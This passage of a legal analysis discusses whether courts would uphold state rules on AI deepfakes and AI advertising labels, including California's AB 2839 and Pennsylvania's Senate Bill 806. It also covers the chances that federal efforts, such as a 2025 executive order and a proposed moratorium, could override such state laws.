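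A court would probably have struck down at least part of the bill as written. It might have struck only the rules on satire and removal and kept the rest, though Mendez refused to save parts of AB 2839. A version with a short label, a full exemption for satire and lawsuits only over proven harm to a candidate would have had a better chance of surviving. But it would have protected voters less, because many damaging deepfakes would have fallen outside it or appeared too late for a candidate to prove harm before the election.

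### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress hasn't passed a general law overriding state AI laws, and the current federal effort seems unlikely to stop the Act. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that unconstitutionally compel AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information. A shop that advertises with AI pictures is arguably a deployer, so the Act could be a target. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to win in court, and the free speech arguments against a label on misleading commercial ads are fairly weak. A new federal statute would be a greater threat. The ban on state AI regulation that the US Senate rejected in 2025 might have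 reached the Act, because the Act applies only to AI content and drafts of the ban spared only some laws that apply to everyone. Pennsylvania's legislators may have made Senate Bill 806 easier for a future Congress to override when they moved it out of the general consumer protection law.
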